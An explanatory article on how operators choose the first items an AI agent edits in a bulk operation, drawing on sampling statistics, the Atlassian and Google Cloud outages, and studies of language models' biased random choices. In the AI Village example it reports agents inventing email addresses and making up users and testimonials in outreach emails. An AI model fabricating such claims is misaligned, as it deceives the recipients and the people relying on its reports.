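# Choosing the first items an AI agent acts on in a bulk operation

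## What a canary slice is and what it has to do

A bulk operation applies one instruction to many separate items, such as customer records, database shards, message recipients or code repositories. Organisations have run such jobs with scripts for decades, and some now give them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each action and carries it out through tools such as a database client, a mail account or a code editor. The items the agent is going to act on make up the target list. A mistake in the instruction, or in the agent's reading of it, can recur across the whole list, so a common safeguard is to let the agent act on a small part first and examine the result before it continues. That part is the canary slice, and the rest of the list is the remainder.

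An operator can choose the first items at random, make sure they include rare kinds, or start with accounts whose owners would lose little if something broke.

Customer records are the most familiar items. The documentation for HubSpot's *Agent CLI*, a command-line tool that lets an agent work on a customer database, lists jobs such as reassigning hundreds of contacts to new owners at once. Salesforce's own account, *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*, describes a far larger operation, in which a sales agent works through hundreds of thousands of potential deals in a nine-hour window every day.

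A shard is one part of a large database and holds many records. An operator might ask an agent to convert a date field on every shard in turn. Each shard is then one item, and a single bad command reaches every record in it. The nearest documented practice is for ordinary software releases at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting each wave of a release on one unit, such as a single server, which may be in one data-centre zone or one "cell", a self-contained copy of the system.

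An operator cannot choose a sensible slice from a list that the agent makes up as it goes. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an example from the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. Four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. They had no fixed target list and invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

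With repositories, building the list can take substantial work. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a team's effort to retire two heavily used datasets on which about 1,800 data pipelines directly depended. The team traced those pipelines with a dependency map and a code search, marked the repositories that needed changes, and had an agent propose the edits. This produced 240 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that take effect once merged. People don't always review changes at this scale. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no person involved, although that total includes changes made by simpler automation as well as by the agent.

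### Canarying in software releases

The word "canary" comes from coal miners, who took the birds underground because they breathe faster than people and are overcome by gas sooner. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, defines the software practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change to a service, along with an assessment of how the change performs. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Engineers send a small portion of the traffic to the new release and compare its error rate with the control's. They continue the release if the rates are similar, and pause and roll back if they are far apart.

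The chapter gives the example of a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If engineers deploy it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If they give it 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20). But an engineer who watches only the overall error rate may mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so Google wants the canary and the control measured separately.

A canary is useful only if it is representative, which Google says depends on several choices. The canary has to be large enough and last long enough to resemble the full deployment, since a handful of queries is poor evidence about a system that handles many different kinds. It also needs enough traffic to give problems a chance to appear, though less is enough if the requests are similar. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour may miss them. The size and duration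 needed also depend on what is measured, because failed queries show up quickly, while a growing queue may take longer to detect or need a larger canary. Google acknowledges that these requirements can be "mutually at odds", since a team that releases twenty times a day, for example, cannot watch each release for a week.

### What changes when the agent edits the items themselves

In a web service, a canary tests a new release, and every further request tests it again. In a bulk operation, the agent changes the items themselves, usually once each, so an operator who wants evidence from more items has to let the agent change more of them. Waiting helps only with slow symptoms, such as a wrong address that nobody notices until the next invoice goes out. Google's related rule for batch systems such as video encoding is that the canary should last at least as long as one unit of work.

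Rolling back an agent's work is also different from rolling back a release. Errors from a bad release stop once engineers withdraw it and new requests go to the old version. Stopping an agent doesn't restore the records it has already rewritten, so somebody has to do that separately, and nobody can unsend an email. Google's 1% figure doesn't account for lasting damage; a footnote limits the analysis to availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks. Some operations do leave time to catch a mistake. A pull request changes nothing in production before the merge, and HubSpot's tool has a dry-run mode that lists the records and values an agent is about to change. However, previewing an edit doesn't test what other systems do after they read it.

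An agent may also edit two accounts with identical fields differently if the model considers each account afresh. If the agent instead writes an ordinary script and runs it on every item, the two accounts get identical edits. This is much like the reproducible builds in Google's release principles, where the same source code should always produce the same program. HubSpot recommends using an agent this way over "a live AI reasoning through each action on the fly".

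*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much repeated runs of the same task differ. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means that all ten runs matched, the order in which agents called their tools scored 0.87 on average. The arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, scored 0.69. In a bulk edit, the agent writes those values into the records.

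Most of this variation was harmless on the tasks tested (writing "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals, for example), and consistent arguments did not predict success. The models were also older, and Yagubyan ran them at a temperature of 1.0, a common default that leaves room for randomness. More worrying for bulk work, arguments varied more when the request was deliberately vague, with a score of 0.52 against 0.72 for clear requests. An operator's instruction is often vague about unusual accounts, because the operator was thinking of the usual ones.

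Some errors are stable, however. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 multi-step questions. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. Yet 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it used at most two different sequences, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1. Answering questions is quite different from editing records, but the distinction between stable and intermittent errors applies to both. A single item of a certain kind in the slice is enough to expose a fault that affects every item of that kind, but it may miss a fault that affects only some of them.

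An item's place in the queue can also matter. According to Tekofsky, when the AI Village agents emailed journalists about a puzzle game they had built, most were accurate at first but began inventing users and testimonials after about five to ten emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the start. For the others, a check of the first five emails could have found no false claims.

### An example with 100,000 accounts

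In an invented example, an agent has to rewrite the billing details of 100,000 customer accounts, stored in 100 shards of 1,000. Of these, 90,000 are free and 10,000 are paying, and 500 of the paying accounts are linked to a parent company. Unknown to the operator, the agent corrupts 40% of the linked accounts and no others.

| Accounts | Number | Corrupted in a full run | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
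| Free | 90,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Paying, not linked | 9,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Paying, linked to a parent company | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

The canary slice is 200 accounts, which happens to equal the number of corrupted accounts. The item is the account because the agent edits accounts one at a time. If it sent one command to each shard instead, the target list would have 100 entries and the smallest possible slice would cover 1,000 accounts.

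The linked accounts show how an average can hide unequal treatment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose that every linked account has the same 40% risk of corruption, and treat similar accounts as repeats of one task. Then *p* is 0.6 for the linked accounts, which gives a score of 0.04. The other accounts score 1, so the average over all 100,000 is about 0.995. If an operator put exactly one linked account into the slice, it would come through intact three times out of five.

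A better model may not remove the difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models and 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that anyone who examines a corrupted account recognises the damage. A billing address can be well formed and still belong to the wrong company. An earlier article in the Spotify series, *Background Coding Agents* (2025), describes a similar problem with code changes. The company's agent can fail by producing no pull request, one that fails the automated tests, or one that passes the tests but is functionally wrong. Spotify considers the last failure the most serious, partly because reviewers have trouble spotting it among thousands of other changes.

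### Two jobs that conflict

A canary slice has to reveal failures and limit the harm they do. Google says canarying should catch defects fast and with "as little impact to your service as possible". AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* also pairs validating the desired outcome with limiting the scope of impact from defects. *Canarying Well*, a talk by Google engineer Davidovič (2018), gives a shorter definition that is compatible with both aims: a partial rollout that is "controlled and observed" and whose purpose is to mitigate risk.

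A canary slice reveals a failure only if it contains an item on which the failure happens and someone notices. Harm depends on how many items the agent damages and how much each one matters. Rabanser and colleagues also measure these two quantities separately. Keeping the slice small limits the number of damaged items. If the agent edits only 200 accounts, it can damage at most 200, provided that the edits don't affect others. How much each damaged account matters depends on which accounts the operator picked.

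For some faults, the same slice can both reveal the fault and limit the damage. If the instruction names the wrong field and the agent spoils every account it touches, any 200 accounts will show it, so the operator may as well use the 200 that matter least. The two jobs can conflict when a fault depends on what an account is like. Damaging an account does little harm when no money moves through it and nothing else depends on it, but those traits may also make it simple to edit. Damage does more harm in accounts with contracts, exceptions and connections to other companies, and an agent has more ways to get those accounts wrong.

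Spotify's dataset migration had a similar divide, but in how uniform the code was rather than in its value. Two of its three pipeline frameworks were fairly standard. The third, Scio, varied so much between teams that the agent's instructions became unwieldy, so Spotify left it out. That was reasonable, but good results on the two standard frameworks were no evidence that the agent could handle Scio.

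In the billing example, an operator who starts with 200 free accounts will do no damage with the slice but will also miss the fault. The slice passes, so the agent continues and corrupts 200 linked accounts. An operator who starts with 200 linked accounts should expect about 80 to be corrupted, and anyone who examines the slice will notice that many. But those 80 belong to paying customers, and the slice has done 40% of the damage of a full run while covering only 0.2% of the target list.

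## When a slice represents the rest

The operator who started with 200 free accounts could truthfully have called them representative, since nine in ten accounts on the list are free. But the word has several meanings that justify different conclusions. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling" in 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six usages they identified. Four of these describe a slice an operator could build: a miniature of the whole list, a set of typical cases, a set that covers every kind, and a random draw.

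Writers also use "representative" as simple praise. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) quotes a description of this usage as a "seal of approval bestowed by the writer". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found unsupported claims of this sort in 10 of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference. In the last usage, the writer says "representative" and then describes exactly how the sample was drawn. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this practice, and it suits canary slices too.

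### What a pass supports

A miniature has the same proportions as the full list. In the billing example, a miniature of 200 accounts would contain 180 free accounts, 19 paying accounts with no parent company and one linked account. If the miniature passes, the operator has some reason to think the overall failure rate is low, which is true here, but one linked account is very weak evidence about the other 499.

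A miniature also becomes impossible to build as the operator adds more properties to match. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, which could balance only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few images in each group. If an operator tries to match 200 accounts to the full list on plan, country, currency and age, some combinations will soon be so rare that their share of the 200 is less than one account.

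*The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) traces the use of typical cases to the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet and his "average man", a person whose every characteristic equals the true value for the population. Investigators who followed him studied typical people and avoided extreme ones. Choosing a slice of ordinary free accounts follows the same approach. If the agent handles the slice correctly, it has understood the instruction and can carry it out on the most common kind of account. That is enough if any fault would affect all accounts equally, reasoning that Baltes and Ralph call the argument from universality. But an operator seldom knows in advance that every possible fault would affect all accounts equally.

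Coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to Noah's Ark, requires at least one item of every relevant kind, in any proportion. If the slice passes, the operator has good evidence that no kind they listed fails every time. The slice is poor evidence of the overall failure rate, because its mix of kinds deliberately differs from that of the whole list. If 50 of the 200 accounts were linked, the operator should expect about 20 corrupted accounts, or 10% of the slice, when the rate for the whole list is 0.2%.

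In a random draw, every account has the same known chance of selection. If the slice passes, the operator can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of the whole list, with a known risk of being wrong. Unlike a coverage slice, the draw doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right kinds of account. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) traces this reasoning to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. He held that the method of drawing justified the conclusion, whatever sample it produced.

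A random sample can still be unrepresentative. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning (2021)* quotes the statistician Frederick Stephan, who remarked in 1939 that long-run guarantees give "little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw". Baltes and Ralph imagine a researcher who picks 10 projects at random from 10,000, of which 70% are open source, and gets only four that are.

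Zhao thinks that social scientists rely too much on randomness, and argues that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however the researchers drew it. Zhao cites an American mental-health survey whose sampling was as random as was feasible. Its core sample was 47.5% male, compared with 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave men's answers more weight. Similar surveys in Germany and Australia adjusted for different features or for none.

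This is a good argument when people know which features matter, but in a bulk operation they may not. An operator who doesn't know about linked accounts can balance the slice on plan, country and currency and still leave them out.

### The list behind the slice

A slice can represent only the list it came from, however the operator picks it. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. Baltes and Ralph warn that "no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame". Bethlehem gives the early example of Willem Kersseboom, who in the eighteenth century used a large amount of material to calculate life tables for well-to-do people in Holland, then applied the results to the whole population. More records of well-to-do people would not have corrected the mistake.

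A bulk operation needs a full list of its items because the agent has to act on each one, and operators can use that list as the sampling frame. This gives them an advantage over researchers. Nobody has a complete list of the world's software projects, for example, and Baltes and Ralph consider missing lists the overwhelming obstacle to random sampling in their field.

Items can also drop out after the draw. Zhao describes how the American magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million people before the 1936 presidential election and received 2.4 million replies. It predicted that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote, but he got 38%. Textbooks usually blame the magazine's mailing lists, which favoured the wealthy, but Zhao notes a rival explanation, that the people who replied differed from those who didn't. An agent can cause a similar problem by skipping accounts that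 are locked or return an error. If it skips 12 of 200 accounts and the other 188 look fine, the operator has learned nothing about the 12, which are probably unusual.

### Atlassian's outage of April 2022

At Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, a slice passed because it came from a different list than the rest. The company wanted to delete an old standalone app, Insight, from customers' sites. A site is the container for all the Atlassian products a customer uses.

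Atlassian (2022) describes three checks that failed to catch the mistake. Engineers reviewed which interface the deletion script called and how, but not the IDs it would receive. They ran the script in staging, a test environment where the IDs did not exist. Finally, they ran it in production on 30 sites, where it deleted Insight from every site and had no other effect.

For the next run, the team that requested the deletion gave the team running the script 883 IDs, but these were for entire sites instead of the app on those sites. The 30 earlier IDs were correct because Atlassian had collected them before this misunderstanding. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning. On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their products back.

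The 30 sites were a good canary slice in most respects. They were production sites, and the engineers used the same script on them as on the rest. But every ID on that earlier list was correct, so any site chosen from it would have passed, whether Atlassian picked at random, balanced large customers against small ones or included every combination of products.

A random draw from the final list would almost certainly have exposed the mistake. If the team had put all 913 entries on one list, 30 with correct IDs and 883 with wrong ones, a random entry would have had about a 97% chance of being wrong. Two random entries would both have been correct only about once in a thousand draws. If the team had treated the first 30 sites as finished and drawn from the other 883, any entry would have revealed the mistake.

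Somebody would still have had to check the result. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert, because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. The first sign was a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the run began. If the script worked at an even pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian did not confirm the connection between the ticket and the script until 52 minutes after the run ended.

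If the team had deleted one entry and then tried to open the site, it would have had only one site to restore, and it had a process for that. It had no process for restoring hundreds of sites, and its first method involved about 70 steps and took around 48 hours per batch.

Atlassian has since promised to try new deletions on its own sites before moving on to customers in stages. In April 2022, such a trial would have exposed the error only if the IDs for Atlassian's own sites had come from the faulty list, which was possible because the 883 sites included some that it owned. In a later update, Atlassian reported that it had designed delayed and recoverable deletions and had reduced the number of services that could delete a site. A simpler safeguard would have been for the script to check that each ID belonged to an app before deleting anything.

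An agent could easily repeat this mistake. It might fetch the first 30 IDs with one query and the rest with another, perhaps after the user reworded the request or the agent lost track of the earlier query. A contact ID and a company ID may look alike, and a tool that accepts both won't return an error.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

A slice from the right list can also miss a fault if nothing triggers it during the trial. At Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 engineers added a feature for extra quota checks and released the new code region by region.

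Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, confirms that this careful rollout never ran the faulty code, because that code ran only after a certain kind of policy change and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, the new code tried to read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly. Google (2025) traced the problem to an invalid automated quota update and put the outage at three hours, although most regions recovered within two.

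The regions with the faulty code had looked healthy for two weeks. Releasing the code in a different order would have had the same result. A longer wait between regions would have helped only if a policy change that triggered the fault had arrived during the wait. The policy itself had no canary, because the database sent it everywhere at once.

Google has promised to spread such data gradually, so that it has time to detect problems. It also says that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have let it catch the fault in staging. But the flag alone wouldn't have been enough, because somebody would also have had to load a policy into staging that made the faulty code run.

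Some mistakes in a bulk operation stay hidden until a later event triggers them. Suppose the agent's mistake on linked accounts shows up only when the monthly invoice job reads the new billing details. If the agent edits a slice on the 3rd and an operator checks for failed invoices on the 4th, before the job has run, the slice will pass. The operator can wait for the next invoice run or, better, run the invoice job on the slice right away without sending the invoices to customers.

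The trigger can also be a property of the item. An agent's script might have a separate branch for accounts with an unpaid bill, and that branch won't run if no account in the slice has an unpaid bill. The operator can have the script record which branches it runs, then compare that record with the full set of branches in the script.

### The same command under the same conditions

A slice also loses its value if the agent changes its method afterwards. For agents that rewrite parts of themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* proposes freezing each new version before any tests begin. If the version could alter itself during the canary, engineers would be watching a different version from the one that passed the earlier audit.

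*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents (2026)* describes a system in which the command changes by design. An agent writes data-processing code and runs it on 10 rows. If the code works, the agent moves to a larger sample. If it fails, the language model reads the error message and writes a new version, which the system tries on a sample of the same size. This is a sensible way to develop code, but only the samples that the final version has processed are evidence about that version. If the agent rewrites the code at the third size, its successes at the first two sizes are evidence only about the old version.

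An operator can keep a script identical by using the same saved file for the slice and the remainder. If the model instead considers each account afresh, the operator can only keep the process similar, by fixing the model version, the instruction and the available tools. It also helps to start each account with an empty conversation history, so that the agent's work doesn't get worse as it moves through the queue, as happened in the AI Village.

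The conditions of the run include the load on the system, the agent's permissions, the monitoring and the speed of the work. An agent might edit the slice one account at a time and then edit the rest in 50 parallel sessions. Two sessions could then change the same parent company's record at once, which could not have happened in the slice. A small test account may also differ from production in these ways.

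Monitoring matters because a pass means only that nobody saw a failure. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations (2026)*, a survey of AI agents that help run online services, recommends returning an agent to "shadow mode" if monitoring coverage changes. The agent would then propose actions without carrying them out until engineers had gathered new canary evidence.

Some differences between the slice and the full run are deliberate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* lists several ways to make a canary safer, such as allowing the agent fewer tools, fewer tool calls or less time. Each of these also makes the canary less like the full run. If an operator turns off the email tool for the slice, the operator will have no evidence about the emails the agent sends during the remainder. The difference in size is unavoidable. A service that stops accepting changes after 10,000 requests in a day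 will cause no trouble for a slice of 200 accounts.

### The frozen-list test

An operator can guard against most of these differences by answering three questions before the run:

1. Is there one frozen list? The operator saves every item that the agent is going to act on, along with its ID, what the ID refers to and any value meant for that item alone, such as a new owner.
2. Did the slice come from that list? The remainder is then everything else on the same list, and nobody runs a second query to find it.
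3. Will the agent run the identical command on both? This includes the trigger and the conditions of the run.

Atlassian's first production run fails the second question because its 30 entries came from an earlier list. Google's rollout fails the third because the trigger was missing. The slice of 200 free accounts passes all three if the operator picked them from the frozen list, but it still misses the fault. The test can show that the slice and the remainder belong to the same operation, but the operator still has to choose the right items.

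A frozen list goes out of date as customers open and close accounts while the agent works. The simplest rule is to leave new accounts for a later list and let the agent skip closed ones, as long as it reports each skip. If an account has changed in a way that affects the edit, the agent should set it aside. Quietly refreshing the whole list would recreate Atlassian's problem, because the remainder would again come from a different source than the slice.

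### Agents that build the list as they go

One objection is that many agents have no list to freeze. When a user asks an agent to "contact everyone affected" or "fix this wherever it occurs", the agent acts on each item as it finds it.

Searching usually changes nothing, so an agent can often finish its search, save the results and stop before it edits anything. Spotify worked this way in its dataset migration. In the AI Village, a pause would have let somebody check the email addresses before the agents used them.

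In some jobs the agent can't find the next item until it has dealt with the last one. For example, it may repair one repository and learn from the failed tests that three others depend on it. Baltes and Ralph describe a similar research method called snowball sampling, in which researchers study a few people and ask them to identify others. The method is useful when no list of the population exists, but it favours well-connected people and can confine the sample to a small part of the population. The first items an agent finds are likely to have the same bias. The first 20 repositories it reaches may all belong to one team and share that team's habits, which would make them a poor canary slice for the rest of the company.

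The operator can freeze such a list in batches. For example, the agent saves a list of the next 300 repositories it can identify. The operator draws a slice from those 300, examines the results and releases the rest if they pass. A pass applies only to that batch, so the next one needs its own slice. Starting the search from several unrelated teams makes each batch more varied. Researchers use diverse starting points for the same reason in a refined form of snowball sampling, although Baltes and Ralph note that critics consider its results less accurate than people generally acknowledge.

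If each action determines the next, the actions can't be batched and a canary slice has little to offer. For agents that modify records or trigger outside processes, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that shadow mode, or having a person approve each action, may be more suitable than a live canary. That is slow, but a slice can't represent the remaining items when the operator doesn't know what they will be.

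## Random slices and who draws them

An operator with a frozen list can draw a random slice in a few lines of code. The usual tool is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. In the billing example, the operator sorts the 100,000 accounts by ID, gives the generator a seed, shuffles the list and takes the first 200. Because the same seed always gives the same sequence, anyone with the same list, seed and code can repeat the shuffle and get the same 200 accounts.

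Another way to draw a random slice is to use a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The operator generates a salt, which is a random string used only for this operation, and attaches it to every account's ID, then hashes each result and takes the 200 accounts with the smallest numbers. The order of the list doesn't affect the draw. If one of the 200 accounts closes before the run, the account with the next smallest number replaces it and the other 199 stay the same. With a shuffle, removing one account from the list can change the whole draw.

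The salt has to be new for each job. If a company hashed the IDs alone, or used the same salt for every job, the same 200 customers would go first in every bulk operation.

The operator first freezes the list, then takes a seed or salt from the computer's own source of randomness and records it with the chosen IDs before the agent edits anything. Without that record, somebody could look at the slice, dislike it and draw again. About 37% of random slices of 200 contain no linked accounts (0.995^200), so someone who redrew until these complicated cases disappeared would need fewer than three draws on average, and the slice they kept would not be random.

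### First rows, newest rows and single pages

It's easier to take the first 200 rows the database returns. If the query doesn't specify an order, the database returns the rows that are quickest to fetch, often in roughly the order it stored them. In the billing example, those might be the oldest accounts, many opened before customers could link an account to a parent company. The newest accounts, by contrast, have few past invoices, expired cards or unpaid bills, so an agent that mishandles any of these could edit 200 new accounts without the mistake showing up.

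Databases store neighbouring records together in blocks called pages. Programs that fetch data over the web also receive it in pages, typically of a hundred or so results. In both cases, the records on a page may have arrived together, perhaps in one import from another company's system, and may share any errors from that import. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has two built-in sampling methods. One selects rows individually, and the other selects whole pages, which is faster but returns clumps of neighbouring records.

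Like a slice of typical accounts, any of these can show that the command basically works. They are poor evidence about the remaining accounts, because the operator chose them by age or origin, which both affect how a record looks. Taking every 500th account from a random starting point is nearly as easy and usually much better, unless the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval.

### What 200 random accounts can reveal

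A random slice gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, which means that the estimates from all possible draws average out to the true rate. A single draw can still be well off. The true rate in the example is 0.2%, so a slice of 200 contains 0.4 corrupted accounts on average. Any single slice contains none, one or occasionally more, so the operator sees a rate of 0%, 0.5% or occasionally higher, but never 0.2%.

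Choosing at random also gives some protection against kinds of account that nobody thought of. If one such kind makes up 1% of the list, a random slice of 200 accounts has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

The protection is weaker for rarer kinds of account. Linked accounts make up 0.5% of the list and appear in about 63% of random slices, but the agent corrupts only 40% of linked accounts. The chance that the slice contains a corrupted account is therefore 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%. The other two-thirds of the time, the slice passes and the agent goes on to corrupt all 200.

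If a random slice of 200 comes out clean, the operator can rule out failure rates above 1.5% with 95% confidence, because at that rate a clean slice would occur only about 5% of the time. But 1.5% of this list is 1,500 accounts. To have a 95% chance of catching the actual fault, the slice would need about 1,500 random accounts. An operator who knows about linked accounts can improve the odds by deliberately including some.

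### When choice outweighs size

A larger slice helps much less if somebody chose the accounts. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much less in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), which gives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here, each account scores 1 if the agent corrupts it and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean score is the failure rate. *f* is the share of the list in the slice. σ is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole list, √(0.002 × 0.998), or about 0.045. ρ is the correlation between being chosen and failing, also over the whole list. It is negative if the accounts that fail are less likely to be in the slice.

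The formula follows from algebra and requires only that the scores are right. Each account gets a second score, which is 1 if it is in the slice and 0 if it isn't. The error of the slice's mean equals the covariance of the two scores divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the second score is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the expression above.

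Suppose an operator chooses 1,000 accounts and none of them fails. The error is −0.002, *f* is 0.01 and √(0.99/0.01) is about 9.95, so ρ is about −0.0045. Meng also derives limits on ρ, and −0.0045 is the lowest value possible here, since a slice can't contain fewer than zero failures. When failures are rare and the slice is small, even leaving out every bad account produces a correlation so small that most people would ignore it.

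About 13.5% of random slices of 1,000 would also contain no corrupted accounts, and each of those would have the same ρ of −0.0045. The advantage of a random draw is that ρ averages zero over repeated draws, with a typical size of about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the length of the list, or about 0.003 for 100,000 accounts.

The difference between choice and bad luck becomes clear in larger slices. Suppose the operator lets the agent edit all 90,000 free accounts and checks every one. The operator still finds no failures, while a random slice of that size would contain about 180. By Meng's measure, which compares expected squared error, the 90,000 free accounts estimate the failure rate about as well as 500 random accounts would, but only the random accounts could reveal the fault.

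Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example. Data from a large election survey implied a correlation ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

An operator can't estimate ρ from the slice alone, because that requires comparing the chosen accounts with ones that weren't chosen. It can be calculated later, once the true figure is known. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official uptake figures as the truth. A company could compare each slice with the final result of the full run. One comparison would reveal little, but twenty might show that the team's usual way of picking accounts makes the agent look better than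 it is.

### Why one shard is a poor 1% sample

A shard in the billing example holds 1,000 accounts, or 1% of the list. If the operator picks the shard at random, every account has the same 1% chance of selection and the estimated failure rate is unbiased. But the shard is much less informative than 1,000 accounts drawn separately, because accounts in the same shard may resemble each other. Statisticians call this a cluster sample.

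They measure the loss with the design effect, which compares the variance of an estimate with the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of equal size it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of accounts in the cluster and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two accounts in the same cluster. If *r* is 0.01, the design effect for a shard of 1,000 accounts is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. The shard then gives about as precise an estimate as 91 accounts drawn separately. A small correlation has a large effect here because each account's outcome is correlated with those of 999 others.

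It could easily be worse if the database kept related companies together, so that all 500 linked accounts were in five of the 100 shards, with 40 corrupted accounts in each. A randomly chosen shard would then have a 5% chance of revealing the fault, compared with about 86% for 1,000 accounts drawn from the whole list. Here *r* would be about 0.037, and the shard would be worth only about 26 accounts drawn that way.

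The value of *r* depends mostly on how the database assigns accounts to shards. If it uses a hash of the ID, each shard is well mixed and *r* should be close to zero. If it groups accounts by region, sign-up date or parent company, *r* may be much higher. An operator who isn't sure can take ten random accounts from each of the 100 shards, which gives the same number of accounts without the clumping.

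That option is unavailable if the agent sends one command to each shard, because 1,000 edited records then count as one trial. If five of 100 shards are bad, the operator would have to draw 45 at random to have a 95% chance of including one. A slice that large offers little protection, so in this case it's better to find out how the shards differ and choose accordingly.

### Asking a language model to pick at random

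The operator might tell the agent to pick 200 accounts at random, but language models seldom give every option an equal chance when a task calls for it. The software around the model draws each next word or word fragment at random, using probabilities that the model computes from patterns it learned in training.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, although not always the same ones.

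Counting a model's answers gives only an estimate of its preferences. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the exact probability that open-weight models, whose internal values are public, give to each number. In all 15 pairs that allowed a comparison, the version trained to follow instructions spread its probability less evenly than the raw model it came from. The trained versions almost never returned the lowest number, the highest number or a multiple of ten. When one small Gemma model chose from 1 to 30, about 97% of its probability was misplaced compared with an even spread. The figure was below 1% for two ordinary random number generators in the same analysis.

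These were small models, and GPT-4o is an old one, but newer and larger models have similar trouble. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models play a security guard who must inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time and two others almost never. An attacker who knew this could target the least-inspected server and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were random. Changing the temperature did not fix the problem in their other tests.

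The size of the bias depends on the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured ±3 and ±7 when choosing from −10 to 10, but were close to even when choosing a four-digit PIN. The prompt's language also mattered. When choosing from −10 to 10, Kimi-K2.5 was fairly even in English but gave the same answer every time in Chinese. Account IDs are more like PINs than single digits, so the results for small ranges may overstate the bias in choosing accounts.

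Separate calls are also a harsh test, because the model has no record of its earlier picks. An agent that names 200 accounts in one reply can avoid repeating itself. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits in one reply, each digit sometimes appeared about equally often. But the models often produced the wrong number of digits, and some replies repeated the same pattern every ten digits.

If the account numbers are arbitrary, a preference for account 42 does no harm by itself. But each account's chance of being picked is then unknown, so the 33% and the 1.5% from the earlier calculations no longer apply. The preferences can also correlate with something that affects the edit, most likely position on the list.

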